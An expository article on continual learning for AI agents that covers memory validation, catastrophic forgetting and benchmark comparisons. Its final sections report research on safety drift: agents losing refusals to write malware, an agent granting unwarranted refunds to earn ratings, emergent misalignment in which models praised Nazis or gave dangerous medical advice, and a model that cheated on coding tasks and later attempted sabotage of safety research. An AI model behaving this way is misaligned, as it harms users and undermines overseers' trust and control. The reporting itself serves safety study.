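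Some memories depend on so many facts that checking them all takes as much work as solving the task again. For example, to confirm which song in a large library is the most played, an agent would have to re-read every play count. Ren and Zhang's method instead checks that the library contains the same songs and that the top few still have the same counts, so it would miss a song that jumped to first place from far down the list.

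To test the method, Ren and Zhang had an agent repeat each of 700 tasks six times. In one version the underlying data stayed the same, and in the other they changed it after the third attempt so that the right answer or recipient was different. The table gives success rates for the last three attempts.

| Memory | Data unchanged | Data changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 68.9% |
| Retrieved without checking | 83.4% | 18.4% |
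| Retrieved with checks | 80.7% | 70.6% |

Without checks, the agent also acted on the wrong target, such as an old payment recipient, in 143 of 849 attempts at tasks that required an action. With checks or with no memory, this happened once. The checks caught all 537 memories that the change had made invalid.

Ren and Zhang wrote the checks by hand for each type of task. Having the model write its own checks also works, but helps less. On 87 tasks of unfamiliar types, this version succeeded 55.9% of the time after a change, compared with 55.2% without memory, and each success cost about 23% less.

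### Choosing a form of memory

For a few dozen tasks of the same kind, keeping the full history in context is a sensible default. It needs no extra software, and every original result stays available if the agent later has to reconsider. However, it becomes expensive as tasks accumulate. If each task adds 2,000 tokens and the agent reads the whole history once per task, it reads about 1.6 million tokens over 40 tasks and about 160 million over 400. *Measure Learning at Steady State* (2026) argues that plain context loses its advantage over long periods for this reason. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers the bill but doesn't stop it from growing.

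An agent with several unrelated jobs should keep a separate history for each. For a long-running job, a store of short entries takes less compute to read than the full history, but it needs rules for adding and removing entries. Keeping the original records also helps, because the agent can then rebuild an entry that turns out to be wrong.

Whether an agent should check its memories before using them depends on how often conditions change. In Ren and Zhang's experiment, unchecked memory raised the success rate by 11 percentage points compared with no memory when it was still right, and lowered it by 50.5 points when it was outdated. Unchecked memory is therefore better than none as long as fewer than about 18% of the memories in use are outdated, but checked memory is better still once more than about 5% are. These thresholds come from one model and one set of tasks, so they are only a rough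 guide.

For payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, the threshold should be much lower. If one stored target in 20 were outdated, an agent without checks would act on the wrong one in about 0.8% of such tasks, judging by the same experiment. Ren and Zhang show that checking costs less than always solving the task again if

C<sub>check</sub> < p · (C<sub>solve</sub> − C<sub>reuse</sub>)

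where p is the chance that the memory is still valid. If solving costs 10 units, reusing a memory costs 2 and 90% of memories are still valid, a check is worthwhile if it costs less than 7.2 units. When a check costs more than that, the agent should solve the task again and leave the memory alone.

The best choice varies so much between tasks and models that a developer should compare options on the agent's own work. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing against three runs: one with the memory wiped before each task, one with the full history in context, and one with a fixed reference document. If the agent does as well with the fixed document as with its memory, it needed better instructions, which a developer can provide without letting it learn.

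## Adapting by changing the weights

An agent can record some changes in a note, such as that Electronics prices are now in a second column. But it usually has to change its weights to learn things that are hard to write down, such as what the vibration of a worn bearing looks like or how a good programmer would finish a half-typed line. Those weights also hold its other abilities, so an update meant for one task can affect all of them.

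### Why new training erases old abilities

Suppose a tiny model predicts how many days a parcel will take. It has two weights and predicts w for a domestic parcel and w + v for a foreign one. It has trained on domestic parcels, which take 2 days, so w = 2 and v = 0. Now it trains only on foreign parcels, which take 6 days, with the loss

(w + v − 6)²

Its first prediction is 4 days too low. Raising w reduces the error as much as raising v, so gradient descent, the usual training method, raises both equally. With a step size of 0.1, each goes up by 0.8 in the first step. Training ends at w = 4 and v = 2. The model now predicts the right time for foreign parcels but predicts 4 days for domestic ones, although domestic delivery times haven't changed.

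With w = 2 and v = 4, the model would have been right about domestic and foreign parcels. But the two solutions fit the foreign parcels equally well, and the loss has no term for domestic parcels. A network can therefore forget one task even when it has the capacity for both.

The psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described this effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single-digit numbers, then to add two. After one round of training on the new sums, the network no longer answered the old ones properly.

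### Networks that stop learning

Loss of plasticity is a separate failure, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They trained one network on thousands of small tasks in turn, each requiring it to tell two kinds of object apart. They tested it only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs didn't lower its score. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model, which has no hidden layers.

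One cause is that units stop responding. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, training no longer changes the unit's incoming weights, and it may keep outputting zero permanently. Weights also tend to grow during long training, which makes each update smaller relative to the weights.

Dohare and colleagues kept the network able to learn by resetting a few little-used units at a time. They measured a unit's usefulness by a running average of

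|output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

A unit with a low value gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights start at zero so that the reset adds no noise to the network's predictions. The reset also erases whatever the old unit encoded. A unit that matters only for a rare task may look useless until the task comes back. itsnva7, in *Continual Learning requires Rethinking Learning Architectures*, raises the same objection to resets in general. The ImageNet networks were also tiny by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much training a large language model can take before this problem appears.

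### Remedies for forgetting

The parcel model shows what the main remedies do. Each row gives its predictions after it has trained on foreign parcels.

| Remedy | Domestic (correct: 2) | Foreign (correct: 6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 |
| Replay of domestic parcels | 2 | 6 |
| Equal penalty on moving either weight | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Penalty only on the weight that domestic parcels use | 2 | 6 |
| Training v alone | 2 | 6 |
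| Staying close to the previous model's answers | 3 | 4 |

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data, so the loss again includes errors on old examples. The developer has to keep old data, which may be private or too large to store. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better*, Christopher Kanan pointed out that a network needs to store something about every task it has learned, and that it's unclear what. Hazard, Fountas and colleagues (2025) report in *SuRe* that replay in language models still does worse than training on all tasks together, especially when there are many tasks. They attribute this to both the choice of examples and the way the model absorbs new knowledge, and their method prioritizes examples that surprise the model.

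A model can also learn things from replay that are no longer true. After the database migration, replaying old price queries would train the agent to use the outdated column. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) object to the usual goal of matching a model trained on all tasks at once, because prioritizing retention can slow adaptation when conditions change.

Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, needs no old examples during later training. It adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

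L(θ) = L<sub>new</sub>(θ) + (λ/2) Σ<sub>i</sub> F<sub>i</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>*)²

Here θ<sub>i</sub>* is the value of weight i after the old task, and F<sub>i</sub> measures how much the old task depends on that weight. F<sub>i</sub> is the average squared slope of the log-probability of the model's outputs with respect to weight i. In the parcel model, domestic predictions don't depend on v, so F is zero for v, and v can move freely to 4. An equal penalty on both weights does worse because it also holds back v.

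Elastic weight consolidation has to store an old value and an importance score for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, this takes an extra 32 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Like any penalty on changing weights, it protects outdated facts along with true ones. According to itsnva7, replay and elastic weight consolidation both preserve old solutions too strongly for a model to learn new information quickly.

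Another approach is to update only a few parameters. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 32, it trains about 262,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. A developer can remove the correction later, but while it is active it affects every input, so the model can still forget what it learned earlier.

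Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, gave a model a large set of memory slots and updated only the slots it used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. For the same amount of new knowledge, the model's score on older questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% when they trained all the weights. The method requires a model with these memory slots in its architecture.

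Distillation trains a model to match the outputs of a teacher. Using the previous version of the model as the teacher reduces forgetting but also slows learning, as in the last row of the table. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a better teacher: the same model with a worked demonstration in its context. The student learns to give similar answers without the demonstration. The teacher's answers show the new skill but otherwise stay close to what the model would have written anyway, so training is less likely to change its other behaviour. However, the model can learn only what it can already do when given a demonstration, and it has to generate many answers during training.

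### Learning while reading

Test-time training changes some of a model's weights while the model processes an input. The model reads a stretch of text, predicting each next word as it goes, then updates those weights to reduce its errors before reading on. The updated weights then hold a compressed version of the text.

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) also trains the model's starting weights so that these later updates work well. A commenter on Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* calls the approach "essentially meta-learned fine-tuning". The 3-billion-parameter model benefited from longer texts as much as an ordinary transformer did, and it ran 2.7 times faster on texts of 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text, probably because compression discards such details. In some versions, the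 weights reset after each input, so nothing carries over to the next session. For an agent with a lasting job, those versions are closer to in-context learning than to a permanent update.

In *Nested Learning* (2025), Behrouz and colleagues at Google treat a network as a set of parts that learn at different speeds. Their Hope model has some blocks that update often, to follow the current text, and others that update rarely, to keep what stays useful. This resembles a tracker that keeps two running averages, one with a step size of 0.1 and the other 0.01. Hope did better than comparable transformers on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. These tests are only indirect evidence of how well an agent would learn on the job over months.

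Constant updating isn't always worthwhile. *Black-Mamba* (2026) compares a frozen forecasting model with two versions that keep learning during use, one after every observation and one selectively. On artificial data whose rule changed, both forecast much more accurately than the frozen model. On real benchmarks, continued learning made almost no difference on average, and only two of those datasets, exchange rates and traffic, had much drift. On the artificial data, updating after every observation lowered the squared error by only 0.3% compared with selective updating. An agent with a reasonable change detector could therefore skip most updates with little loss of accuracy.

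### Eight methods on the same tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) is the most direct comparison of learning in text with learning in weights. It tests eight methods, mainly on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with extended reasoning turned off.

| Method | How it learns from each stage |
|---|---|
| GEPA | Rewrites the system prompt and keeps the best-scoring version |
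| ACE | Edits a written playbook |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains all the weights on correct answers |
| SDFT | Trains on the new stage while staying close to the previous stage's model |
| GRPO | Samples eight answers per question and reinforces those with above-average rewards |
| SDPO | Compares the model's own answers in pairs and reinforces the better one |
| Cartridges | Freezes the weights and trains a compressed block of context |
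| In-place TTT | Adjusts some weights during each input, then resets them |

The SDFT here is the weaker kind, which uses the previous model as its teacher, so its results provide little evidence about Shenfeld and colleagues' original method.

The model goes through several stages, usually with 500 training examples each. After every stage, the researchers test it on all stages. If R<sub>i,j</sub> is the accuracy on stage j after training on stage i, and K is the last stage, they measure forgetting by backward transfer:

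BWT = average of (R<sub>K,k</sub> − R<sub>k,k</sub>) over all stages k before K

If a model answers 60% of finance questions correctly just after the finance stage and 35% after the last stage, the finance stage contributes −25 percentage points. A similar measure, forward transfer, compares the model's accuracy on a stage's questions just before it trains on that stage with the original model's accuracy on the same questions.

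#### New domains

In one sequence, the model learned to call software tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. ACE had a similar but milder problem. Only SDFT ended with all three scores at or above the untrained model's. Cartridges and In-place TTT forgot less than the prompt methods but didn't steadily learn the new tasks.

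Forgetting in a prompt is easier to fix than forgetting in weights. GEPA did not change the weights, so a developer could save the finance prompt and reload it for finance questions, much as Philip and colleagues keep a separate memory for each kind of job. The scores may also overstate how much knowledge the model lost, because each task required a different answer format and a correct answer in the wrong format scored zero.

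#### Changed facts

For another test, the researchers compared versions of Wikipedia from four dates between November 2025 and February 2026. In each of three stages, the methods learned from 500 changed facts or from the articles about them. The tests used 50 changed facts and 50 unchanged ones.

GRPO, a form of online reinforcement learning, improved the most of any method that updates all the weights. Its score on changed facts was 1.6 points above the untrained model's on average and 6.2 points above it at the second stage. Its score on unchanged facts did not fall, while SDFT's fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

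But GEPA, which writes new facts into the prompt, scored highest of all eight methods on changed facts, at 0.24 in the last stage. Its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Part of its lead may come from tuning for this kind of question, because it chose its prompts by their score on a validation set of changed facts. Online reinforcement learning was the best way to put new facts into the weights, but writing them into the prompt may work better.

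Some of the supposed factual changes in the test were only edits to a page. For example, the test treats Buenos Aires as the new answer for São Paulo's twin city, but São Paulo has several twin cities. The researchers made a cleaned version that kept only real factual changes and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. On this version, SDFT did not damage the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but neither SDFT nor supervised fine-tuning taught it the changed ones. GRPO and SDPO scored about 0.22 in the last stage, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. That difference equals two or three more correct answers on 50 questions, the size of the original test sets.

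The model may have learned so little from supervised fine-tuning because each stage made only about 16 updates, all with tiny steps. The researchers had cut the step size to a tenth of the usual value because the model collapsed within about one stage at the usual size. A developer who wants to change a few facts in the weights may have little room between an update too small to have any effect and one large enough to ruin the model.

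GRPO has a limitation of its own. For each of the eight answers to a question, it calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If all eight answers are wrong, they have equal rewards and the model learns nothing from the question. A model that guesses a new fact 1% of the time would produce at least one correct answer in only 8% of groups. GRPO is thus better at strengthening answers the model sometimes gives than at teaching it something it would never guess.

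#### Noisy rewards

In the third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would be higher or lower after 30 days. A report contains at most a weak hint of the price change, so most of the reward is noise. GRPO's accuracy dropped on both past and future years.

Suppose six of the model's eight answers are "up" and two are "down", and the share price rises by chance. The "up" answers get an advantage of 0.58 and the "down" answers −1.73, so training makes "up" more likely for similar reports. An agent makes the same mistake when it stops using a good tool after one unlucky failure, but here the mistake is stored in the weights. Training on facts from Wikipedia avoids this problem because the same answer gets the same reward every time.

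SDFT did best, and its accuracy on future years rose to about 62%. But by the end, the only future year left was 2020, which had 50 test reports. Random guessing would get at least 31 of those 50 (62%) right about 6% of the time. And if 62% of the stocks moved in the same direction, a model that always predicted that direction would also score 62%. The drop in GRPO's accuracy is consistent with how GRPO works, but SDFT's success is weak evidence that it learned something lasting about the stock market.

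#### Tasks on a website

In the last test, which is the closest to agent work, an agent carries out a chain of steps in Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. With an ACE playbook, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step chains, up from 32.4%. Before training, Qwen3-8B completed no chain longer than one step. After supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by a larger model, it completed 40% of three-step chains and 6.7% of ten-step chains.

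Changing the text and changing the weights both helped, but the 8-billion-parameter model learned from a more capable teacher, which a deployed agent may not have. ACE also had no separate set of test chains, so its playbook may have helped partly because the agent had already seen those chains.

### Bosch's changing products

Predictive maintenance at Bosch, which Feuerriegel studied, is better suited to weight updates. The model predicts maintenance needs from machine data, which an agent can't turn into notes, and it must keep what it has learned about older products. Researchers call this a domain-incremental problem because the task stays the same while new kinds of input arrive.

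A separate model for each product configuration would avoid forgetting, but whenever Bosch introduced a new configuration, its model would have to start with little data. Feuerriegel's comparison included such models, along with methods that adapt a model to a new kind of input. The continual learning approach also used robust optimisation, which looks for a solution that works even under unfavourable conditions. Besides the cut of more than 40% in cost-related indicators, continual learning methods made better predictions than the alternatives.

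This strongly supports protecting old knowledge when it remains useful, but it is weaker evidence about a database migration, where some of the old knowledge becomes false. The cost figure also comes from experiments on Bosch's data, so a factory's actual savings could differ.

### Does open-ended learning need new weights?

Steven Byrnes, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that text in a model's context can't replace learning in the weights when a subject is really new. He imagines a language model trained on data with all traces of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that the books don't answer or develop the subject further, however long it reasoned.

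He argues that a model has a limited number of steps in which to build one idea on another. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. When a transformer processes a token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so a model with 36 layers has at most 36 steps to make sense of the textbook before it writes its next word. For the following word, it starts again at the bottom layer with the same weights. A student's brain changes over the weeks she spends reading the book, so a sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week makes sense in the fourth.

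One commenter replied that a model can write down what it has worked out. Each word goes back in at the bottom layer, so a thousand words of reasoning allow up to 36,000 steps in a row. The model might write an explanation of matrices that its lower layers can use immediately, and reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations. Byrnes answered that these notes are just a longer textbook, because the model still has to understand them from scratch every time it produces a word.

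The disagreement is about whether a short note can make a difficult concept easy to use. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 entries can carry only about 17 bits, far less than the internal state that produced it contains. But a good definition can save many steps, as when a programmer calls a function without rereading its code. Such shortcuts may stop working when dozens of unfamiliar concepts depend on one another.

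Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, which would require training a large model from scratch. A test that needs less compute could use an invented subject with an adjustable number of layers of definitions. One copy of a model would get the subject as text, and another would be trained on that text. If Byrnes is right, the first copy should fail beyond a certain number of layers, however many notes it writes, while the second should keep improving.

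Byrnes also cites models' tendency to fall back on familiar concepts in very original work. He observed this in earlier models, and models have advanced quickly since, especially in mathematics. Even if text failed, today's weight updates might not work better. In the cleaned Wikipedia test, supervised fine-tuning didn't teach the model even single facts. When another commenter mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, a Sakana AI method from February 2026 that turns a document directly into a LoRA correction, Byrnes replied that this isn't the kind of continual learning he means.

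### The case for text

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that long contexts, short memories and detailed documentation are enough for most practical work. After each task, the agent writes a few facts that stay in its context permanently and longer documentation that it can look up. Its general intelligence improves only when the developer releases a new model, which takes over the notes and condenses them.

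The essay illustrates this with invented numbers. A model has a context of 1 million tokens and reserves half for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the other half is full after 50 days. By then a new model may be available. If it added only 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

These figures show that space needn't be a problem, but they don't include the cost of reading up to 500,000 tokens of memories for every task, or the risk that some memories are wrong. The author expects models to get better at both writing and using notes, and suggests training them by having one copy write notes and scoring how well later copies perform with them. Most of the later tasks would be similar to the first copy's, but about 10% would be unrelated, so that models also learn when to ignore a note. The essay presents this as an untested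 sketch.

The approach has a practical advantage when models change often. A company that has trained its own version of a model must repeat the work for each new release, whereas it can give its notes to the new model unchanged. Notes are also easier to check. Weight changes need version control and tests for lost skills, as *Physical AI* (2026) points out for robots, and people usually find them harder to inspect than text, a concern in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*

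Recent benchmarks don't clearly favour either changing the weights or supplying new information as text. In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) tested models on real events in chronological order. Most existing methods had trouble, including ordinary document retrieval and several kinds of training. Their proposed method keeps the weights fixed and arranges the retrieved evidence by how events developed, which suggests that better organisation can fix some failures of the text approach. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* also finds systematic failures in both approaches, using news, software changes and users' personal histories. Its questions test more than recall of a new fact. For example, a model may have to combine the fact with older knowledge or recognise that it is relevant when nobody mentions it.

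The case for giving an agent new information as text is convincing when the job mostly requires current facts and company rules. An agent that answers phones can learn the new opening hours from a sentence in its context. The case is weak for jobs like the one at Bosch, where the experience consists of machine data and the old models can't read about a new product. Byrnes's argument concerns a third kind of work, developing new fields of knowledge, where the question is still open. Knoche argues that weight-based learning may be closer than most people assume, which would make it an option for more jobs.

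Many developers can adapt a model to new policies without training it to forget the old ones. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service model that learns from its failures in production while the company keeps revising its policies. Each training example contains the policy that applied when the failure occurred and a corrected answer that follows it. The developers keep examples from outdated policies unchanged, because the model is supposed to learn to follow whichever policy is in its input. When a policy changes, the company can give the model the new text. The developers also limit repetition. For instance, they usually keep at most two examples of each situation in which customers repeatedly ask for a handoff.

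## How learning from ordinary use changes safety behaviour

An agent that learns from ordinary work can become more willing to carry out harmful requests, even if nobody attacks it and all the tasks it learns from are harmless. This is a kind of behavioural drift, a gradual change in what a system tends to do. To measure it, researchers give an agent the same harmful requests before and after it learns. The refusal rate is the share it turns down, and the attack success rate is the share it carries out. The two may not add up to 100%, because an agent can also agree to a request and then fail to complete it.

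### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call it "misevolution" when an agent improves itself and ends up with harmful behaviour that nobody intended. They studied changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the series of model calls it makes for each task). The table gives one result each for weights, memory and workflow, with the effect of a simple remedy.

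| What changed | What the agent learned from | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Qwen2.5-7B) | Coding problems it set itself | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Memory (Qwen3-Coder-480B) | Three rounds of bug fixing | Refusals to write malware | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (Qwen2.5-72B) | 20 rounds of optimisation on coding problems | Refusals to write malware | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

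The weights change through Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and then solves them. Running the code shows whether an answer is right, so the method needs no human examples. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way. On a set of about 21,000 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points, depending on the model. A 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 50 of 160 requests for malware before the training and only one afterwards. In a separate run with a test every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

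SEAgent, which learns to use desktop software by practising what it failed at, became somewhat less cautious with training. Before training, it refused to insert a horrific picture into a video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it did. It completed unsafe actions in 55.3% of test cases, up from 39.5%. It had also become much better at ordinary tasks, and its success rate in one code editor rose from 13% to 40.5%. Some of the extra unsafe actions may therefore reflect greater skill rather than less caution, though a model acting as judge also found unsafe intentions more often.

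The bug-fixing agent learned only by adding written strategies to its memory, and its weights did not change. Before it added them, it refused 159 of the 160 malware requests and fully carried out one. Afterwards, it refused 87, fully carried out 33, and neither refused nor succeeded in the other 40 cases.

An agent can also learn from its memory to seek good ratings at the expense of safety. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history showing which past actions had earned high scores. Without the histories, none of seven models acted unsafely. With them, in one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro acted unsafely in 39 cases and GPT-5 in 14. In one case, a user had been shot, and the history suggested that patients preferred reassurance to being sent to hospital. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended deep breathing, while Claude Sonnet 4 told the user to call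 the emergency services. The researchers designed the histories to make bad actions look rewarding, so these figures don't measure how often good ratings and safety conflict in real jobs.

An agent that built its own history over 100 simulated customer conversations behaved stably until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds lead to high ratings. In Nakayashiki's experiment, by contrast, one lucky success hardly influenced which tool a model chose, perhaps because the model could also see a long record of results. The refund agent had no such record to check its conclusion against, and generous refunds may also attract more people who ask for them.

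The optimised workflow may refuse less often because it generates three answers and has a model choose one. If each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, and the model picks a refusal only when all three are refusals, the new refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8%. That is close to the measured 5.6%, although three attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent. A change that looks like routine quality control can therefore make an agent less safe.

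Shao and colleagues tested tool reuse by giving eight models 25 pairs of tasks. A model could write a tool for a harmless first task, such as unpacking an archive, and reuse it in a second task where security mattered. On average, the models handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases. The researchers did not compare them with models that wrote new code for the second task, so it's unclear how much of the problem comes from reuse. In another test, which did involve an attacker, models packaged code from the internet that contained hidden malware. Even the most cautious model refused only 7.3% of the time.

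Most of the remedies were extra instructions. Telling the bug-fixing agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself restored some refusals without reducing the number of bugs it fixed. Telling the workflow to avoid unsafe answers helped a little, and telling a model to check internet code for safety raised its refusals from 7.3% to 69%. To reverse the safety loss caused by changes to the weights, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This recovered most of the loss, but the improvement was only 13 of 400 requests, so part of it may be chance. No remedy in the table restored safety to its original level.

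### Memories of harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at memory. They kept the weights of seven models fixed and let them collect experience from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. They used two memory systems: Agent Workflow Memory, which stored procedures before the safety tests began, and ReasoningBank, which added lessons while the agent worked. The table gives attack success rates for four of the models before and after they received memories from Agent Workflow Memory.

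| Model | Harmful browser tasks | Other risky web tasks | Hazardous household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% → 50% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% → 23% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% → 61% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% → 77% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

The rate rose for all seven models on all three tests. With only 100 browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's increase on that test could be due to chance, but increases in all 21 comparisons are hard to attribute to chance. With ReasoningBank, the rates rose early and then stayed above their starting level. In the longest run, which used Qwen3-32B and lasted more than 800 steps, the rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%.

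Longer prompts can also make a model less reliable. To rule out this explanation, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra system instructions of the same average length. GPT-4o's attack success rate on browser tasks was then 38%, close to the original 37% and below the 51% with ReasoningBank memories. This is good evidence that the memories' content matters. However, the extra text elaborated on the agent's instructions and could have made it more careful, so unrelated text of the same length would have been a cleaner comparison.

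Three annotators examined cases where a model acted safely without memories and unsafely with them. Some memories described actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a kitchen. Others contained general routines, such as opening a container and placing an object inside. In 18% to 39% of the cases from the household tests, depending on the model, the memory had instead helped the agent write its plan in a valid format. Without the memory, the agent had failed because of formatting errors, so these cases don't show that it became more likely to choose harmful actions.

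Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe. Zhao and colleagues also added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the harmless experience. Safety got worse when those memories showed the agent carrying out the requests. Attack success rose much less when some or all of them showed refusals, but the agent then refused too often and so completed fewer legitimate tasks.

### Why harmless experience weakens refusals

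An agent that does only harmless tasks has no reason to refuse, so all its successes are examples of carrying out a request. Suppose an assistant has stored 300 successful routines for booking, buying and posting things online. If somebody asks it to post a false accusation, it will retrieve routines for writing and publishing posts, none of which includes a reason to stop. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that more memories make the problem worse.

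Training the weights can have the same effect without any retrieval. In the parcel example, the model forgot domestic delivery times because the loss had no term for them. When a model is trained on coding problems, the loss likewise has no term for refusing to write malware. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else, with nothing to protect it from later updates.

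The training method also affects how much safety behaviour changes. Shao and colleagues took the correct solutions that a coding model had produced under Absolute-Zero and fine-tuned the original model on them with ordinary supervised learning. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, whereas after reinforcement learning it was 63.5%. The researchers found nothing harmful in the training data. The result comes from a single model, but it agrees with the Wikipedia experiment, in which reinforcement learning also disturbed existing knowledge less than some other training methods.

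Both studies show that safety can decline without harmful experience, and that changing the memory alone is enough to cause this. The pattern over time differed somewhat. Self-training caused a gradual decline, the refund agent changed suddenly, and the agents with ReasoningBank mostly levelled off. They may have levelled off partly because they normally read only three memories at a time, which limits how much a growing store can influence them.

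Neither study followed agents in real use or estimated how often people make such requests, so their percentages aren't rates of actual harm. Neither study compared the agents with frozen systems of equal skill, which would help to separate the agents' willingness to carry out harmful requests from their ability to do so. A higher attack success rate shows that an agent complies with more harmful requests, but it doesn't show that the agent has harmful goals of its own.

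### Emergent misalignment

A small set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond the task it trains on. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment on this effect, published in 2025, in which GPT-4o learned to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, which, unlike misevolution, starts from examples of bad behaviour.

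*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) suggests that models learn a general tendency to misbehave because it fits the training examples better than a narrow one and is more stable. A model can still learn the narrow one if training penalises other changes. The general tendency seems to exist before this training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a few directions in a Qwen model's internal activations that correspond to personas. Blocking them during training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) links similar features to web pages about villains and domination.

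An agent that learns from ordinary use would probably encounter bad examples mixed with many good ones. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard test questions, but when the prompt asked for answers in a code template, 22.3% were misaligned. A coding agent could therefore pass a general safety test and still misbehave in its usual working environment.

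Several other kinds of learning can cause emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues observed it after reinforcement learning (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2026). Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues produced it with examples in the prompt, without changing any weights (*Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, 2026). Owain Evans describes an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and later attempted sabotage while helping with safety research (80,000 Hours, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*). *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can also cause misalignment. If that holds for agents in use, mistaken corrections from users could be a risk, even when well meant.

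In the latest follow-up, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) question how researchers measure the effect. They tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models, using 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall scores often misbehaved in very different ways. Comparing only the overall score before and after an update could therefore miss an important change, such as a model becoming more deceptive but less hostile.

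### Could an agent's goals change?

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Subramani, Arike and colleagues argue that an agent's goals themselves might change after release, and describe three ways this could happen. They consider current models very weak continual learners, so much of the argument concerns future systems.

#### Training the developer did not select

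Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. But a strong continual learner might do most of its learning after release, on whatever tasks its users give it. The main post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes this as an extra training phase with the objective of doing well at the job. Some jobs have poor incentives. For example, people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and people in sales can become more manipulative. Tasks that last for weeks might also train an agent to plan further ahead to achieve an outcome.

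Researchers have observed parts of this process. Self-training on harmless material can weaken a model's refusals, a customer-service agent can learn to give refunds in order to get good ratings, and training on bad code can change how a model behaves in unrelated conversations. It is still conjecture that doing ordinary jobs would give an agent lasting goals that it pursues outside those jobs.

#### Reflection on goals

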